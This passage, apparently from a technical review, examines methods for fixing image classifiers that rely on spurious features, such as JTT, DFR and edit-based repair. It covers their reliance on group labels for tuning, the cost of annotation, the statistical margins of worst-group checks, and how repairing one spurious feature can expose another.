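Other methods try to find the rare groups from the model's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the best known of them, JTT. The developers train a first model for a limited number of passes and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a second model with the loss

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

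where $\lambda$ is greater than 1, so that each mistake counts several times. If the first model relies on the background, its mistakes should include many birds on the wrong one. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data.

This training requires no background labels, but the developers have to choose $\lambda$, the number of passes for the first model, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. They also tried choosing them without group labels, by average accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the examples, and Learning from Failure trains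 a deliberately biased model to identify unusual examples.

| | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. It then does worse than ordinary training, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour weaker penalties and longer training, both of which let the model overfit.

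JTT therefore takes human time, up to 98 minutes on Waterbirds. Smaller validation sets can work. Waterbirds accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the set, but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. (The paper's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but its figures show it on Waterbirds.) A twentieth of the set contains about seven waterbirds on land, so one picture changes that group's measured accuracy by about 15 points, and bad settings can easily score well.

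Kirichenko and colleagues observed in 2022 that virtually all methods tuned their settings with group labels. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to train the model. The Waterbirds results support this argument. JTT reached 86.7% when it used 1,199 labels for tuning, and DFR reached 92.9% when it used the same labels for both tuning and training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

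Recent papers are more open about this, but many still tune in the same way. In its comparisons, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the best version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods meant to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it overstates what a developer without labels could expect from them. *ProME* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sort the methods they compare by access to group labels, and list JTT among those that use the labels for validation.

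Other recent work reduces the number of labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses group labels for 15% of CelebA's validation set and divides them between predicting groups and choosing settings. That is about 3,000 labels, or four hours of work at 4.9 seconds each. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with a reference set of about 60 examples, one tenth of its usual size. Its standard procedure also uses group labels to select the model. The paper reports that the method doesn't need those labels when the validation data resemble the test data, as they do on Waterbirds. In practice, making the two similar may itself require knowing the groups.

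Some methods reportedly need no group labels at any stage. *SAGE* (2026) lists one, DISC, at 88.7% on Waterbirds, about four points below DFR. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA for a method it calls fully group-unsupervised. That method adapts a large pretrained vision transformer, so comparing its results with DFR's on ResNet50 does not isolate the effect of the repair.

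*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses edited pictures instead of group labels for both training and model selection. Software compares the pictures a model gets wrong with those it gets right, suggests what might be misleading the model, and edits that part of the training pictures. On Waterbirds, the method beat those that use group labels when it could choose from a library of the benchmarks' own edits, such as exact background replacement. But someone who builds such a library already knows most of the information in a group label. When software had to generate the edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

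These results weaken the older objection that repair methods that don't use group labels fail when tuned fairly. A developer considering one of these methods should still ask how its researchers chose the learning rate, the stopping point and the final model.

### Tuning in explanation-driven methods

Repairs based on explanations raise the same question. Clarify's average results use the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy, so the figure of 2.7 minutes per person does not include the group labels needed to choose that phrase. SLIM's 120 judgements also exclude any group labels used to choose how many pictures to select. CRAYON has two penalty weights to set. A developer could compare settings by asking people to judge new maps after each attempt, but each attempt would add hundreds of judgements.

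If a developer used the whole Waterbirds validation set to tune SLIM, labelling it would add 98 minutes to the nine minutes of judgements, for a total of 107. Those labels alone would be enough for DFR, which needs no explanations. Leaving tuning out of the annotation count can therefore make an explanation-driven method appear to need a tenth of the annotation time that group labels do, when it actually needs slightly more.

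Repairs along a concept direction use group labels more directly. People label which pictures contain the artefact, and these labels combined with the class labels form the group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* chose settings for such repairs by average accuracy across the groups of a validation set. For both projection and the penalty along the direction, this score often predicted test results poorly. In one experiment, labels from SpRAy clusters made the problem worse. One of the penalty's top candidates would have done about as well on the test as the best model chosen with true labels. But because the cluster labels were noisy, a different model scored highest, and it did worse on the test than projection and Group DRO.

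Not every method needs group labels for tuning. Ross and colleagues set the strength of their penalty by making two loss terms about equal, which takes no labels. Ahsan and colleagues' results changed little over a wide range of settings. Once a person has chosen which concepts to remove from a concept bottleneck model, or which components to remove with SpuFix, the software removes them, leaving little to tune. A developer with no group labels may do better with such a method than with one that has a higher published score but several sensitive settings.

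### Somebody has to know the feature

The time comparisons so far favour group labels for common features, but they apply only if somebody has already identified the feature. A worker can't label plasters in skin photographs unless the developers ask about plasters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, because practitioners must know about the spurious feature to define the groups used for tuning, which may be difficult in real applications.

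Alavi cites a proof that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data, such as a group label, a rejected attribution map or a valid edit.

Boxes around the object and yes-or-no answers about attribution maps provide this information without anyone naming the spurious feature. This is the strongest case for explanation-driven repair, since developers can't use group labels until they have identified the feature. After that, they can switch to group labels. For example, they might spend half an hour of crowd time finding a spurious feature through a network's units, as in Moayeri and colleagues' study, and then collect 120 group labels in ten minutes instead of drawing masks.

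Naming the feature doesn't guarantee good labels. Suppose workers label the backgrounds of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set and get 10% wrong. They would correctly mark 50 of the 56 birds on land, but would also mark 106 of the 1,057 on water as on land. Two-thirds of the pictures marked as the rare group, waterbirds on land, would then actually show birds on water. If the model's true accuracy were 60% on land and 97% on water, its measured accuracy for the rare group would be 85%. A second person could correct most of these errors by checking only the 156 pictures marked as on land, which takes 13 minutes.

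### How many labels a check needs

The developers also have to find out whether the repair worked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ random examples from a group right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The next table gives the margin at 80% accuracy. Its last two columns assume that the group makes up 5% of its class, as waterbirds on land do in the Waterbirds training set, and that a person labels random pictures of the class at 4.9 seconds each.

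| Examples from the worst group | Margin of error | Pictures to label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 1,000 | 82 min |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 4,000 | 5.4 h |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 20,000 | 27 h |

If accuracy measured on 50 examples is 80%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Fifty examples are therefore enough to confirm a rise from 28% to 72%, like CRAYON's on birds, but not to choose between two repairs that differ by three points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Labelling is much quicker for a common group, because almost all of the first 200 examples labelled will belong to it.

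Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest of several measurements, which makes it look worse than it is in small samples. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% in all four groups and the developers tested 50 examples from each, the lowest measured figure would be about 74% on average. Measuring accuracy on the pictures used for tuning makes it look better than it is, because the developers picked the settings that happened to do well on them. For a fair check, the developers therefore need to label more pictures that were not used in tuning.

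Published comparisons have the same limits. CelebA's test set contains only 180 images of blond men, so each image changes the group's accuracy by about 0.6 points. SLIM's lead over CnC on this task, 89.4% to 88.8%, amounts to about one image. Repeating the training runs reduces the uncertainty from variation between models, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few images.

If software can change the feature in a picture, developers can check the model with much less labelling. Alavi derives a bound for this case. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on ordinary pictures and $c$ the share of edited pictures on which its prediction changes. Let $\bar\delta$ be an upper limit, from an audit by people, on the share of edits that damaged the real evidence. With high probability, the error rate on validly edited pictures is then at most

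$$e + \varepsilon_1 + \frac{c + \varepsilon_2}{1 - \bar\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ allow for sampling error. Suppose a bird classifier gets 5% of 1,000 ordinary pictures wrong, its prediction changes on 3% of 1,000 pictures with replaced backgrounds, and a person finds no damaged birds among 200 of the edits. The error rate on edited pictures is then at most 17%, with 95% confidence. At five seconds per edit, the audit takes 17 minutes, and nobody labels a background.

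The bound assumes that the audit makes no mistakes and that the software doesn't tend to reject the edits that would have changed the prediction. It applies only to pictures with the kind of background the edits produce. If those backgrounds are random, the error rate could be much higher in the group where the background always misleads.

### When one repair exposes another spurious feature

A model can pass a check on one spurious feature while getting worse in another respect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual evaluation only shows whether a model avoids the known feature, and that removing that feature can lead the model to use another. Alavi credits a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, with documenting this effect. Their dataset, UrbanCars, has two spurious features, the background and an object that appears with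 the car. Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one increased its reliance on the other.

Alavi's simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. The real evidence has a strength $s_c$, and each spurious feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$. A feature that agrees with the correct label adds its strength to the score, and one that disagrees subtracts it. The model classifies a picture correctly if

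$$s_c + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums include only features that the developers haven't repaired. In an invented skin classifier, the lesion has a strength of 1.2, the ruler 1.0 and the plaster 1.5. The table shows the score for each kind of picture, and a negative score means a wrong diagnosis.

| Ruler | Plaster | No repair | Ruler repaired | Plaster repaired |
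|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

In the third row, the lesion and the ruler together outweigh a misleading plaster before any repair. Repairing the ruler removes its accidental help, so the model starts to misdiagnose those pictures. The model's reliance on the plaster hasn't increased, but a developer who measured accuracy only on pictures with a misleading plaster would conclude that it had. The worst score still improves, from −1.3 to −0.3. Alavi proves that in this model, repairing another feature never lowers worst-group accuracy over all combinations, even though it can lower accuracy for individual groups.

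In the last column, repairing only the plaster makes every score positive, because the lesion is then stronger than the remaining spurious feature. This suggests that developers can save time by repairing the strongest spurious feature first. They may need fewer rounds, and they don't have to repair every feature they find. They can rank the features by changing each one in a sample of pictures and measuring how much the model's output changes.

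The evidence for this theory comes mostly from settings close to its assumptions. In simulations, it predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. But when only half of the training examples had been edited, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred. Alavi reports that deep networks also showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images. Features may interact differently in large models. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers with several spurious features, describes the effects of such interactions as unknown.

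Each new feature adds a round of searching, labelling and checking, and the checks take longer. Two classes and one spurious feature that is either present or absent make four groups, two such features make eight, and three make 16. If each of two features misleads in 5% of a class, independently of the other, both mislead in only 0.25% of it. Finding 50 such pictures at random would mean looking through 20,000 and answering two questions about each. At 4.9 seconds per answer, that takes more than 54 hours, compared with 82 minutes to find 50 examples with only one feature.
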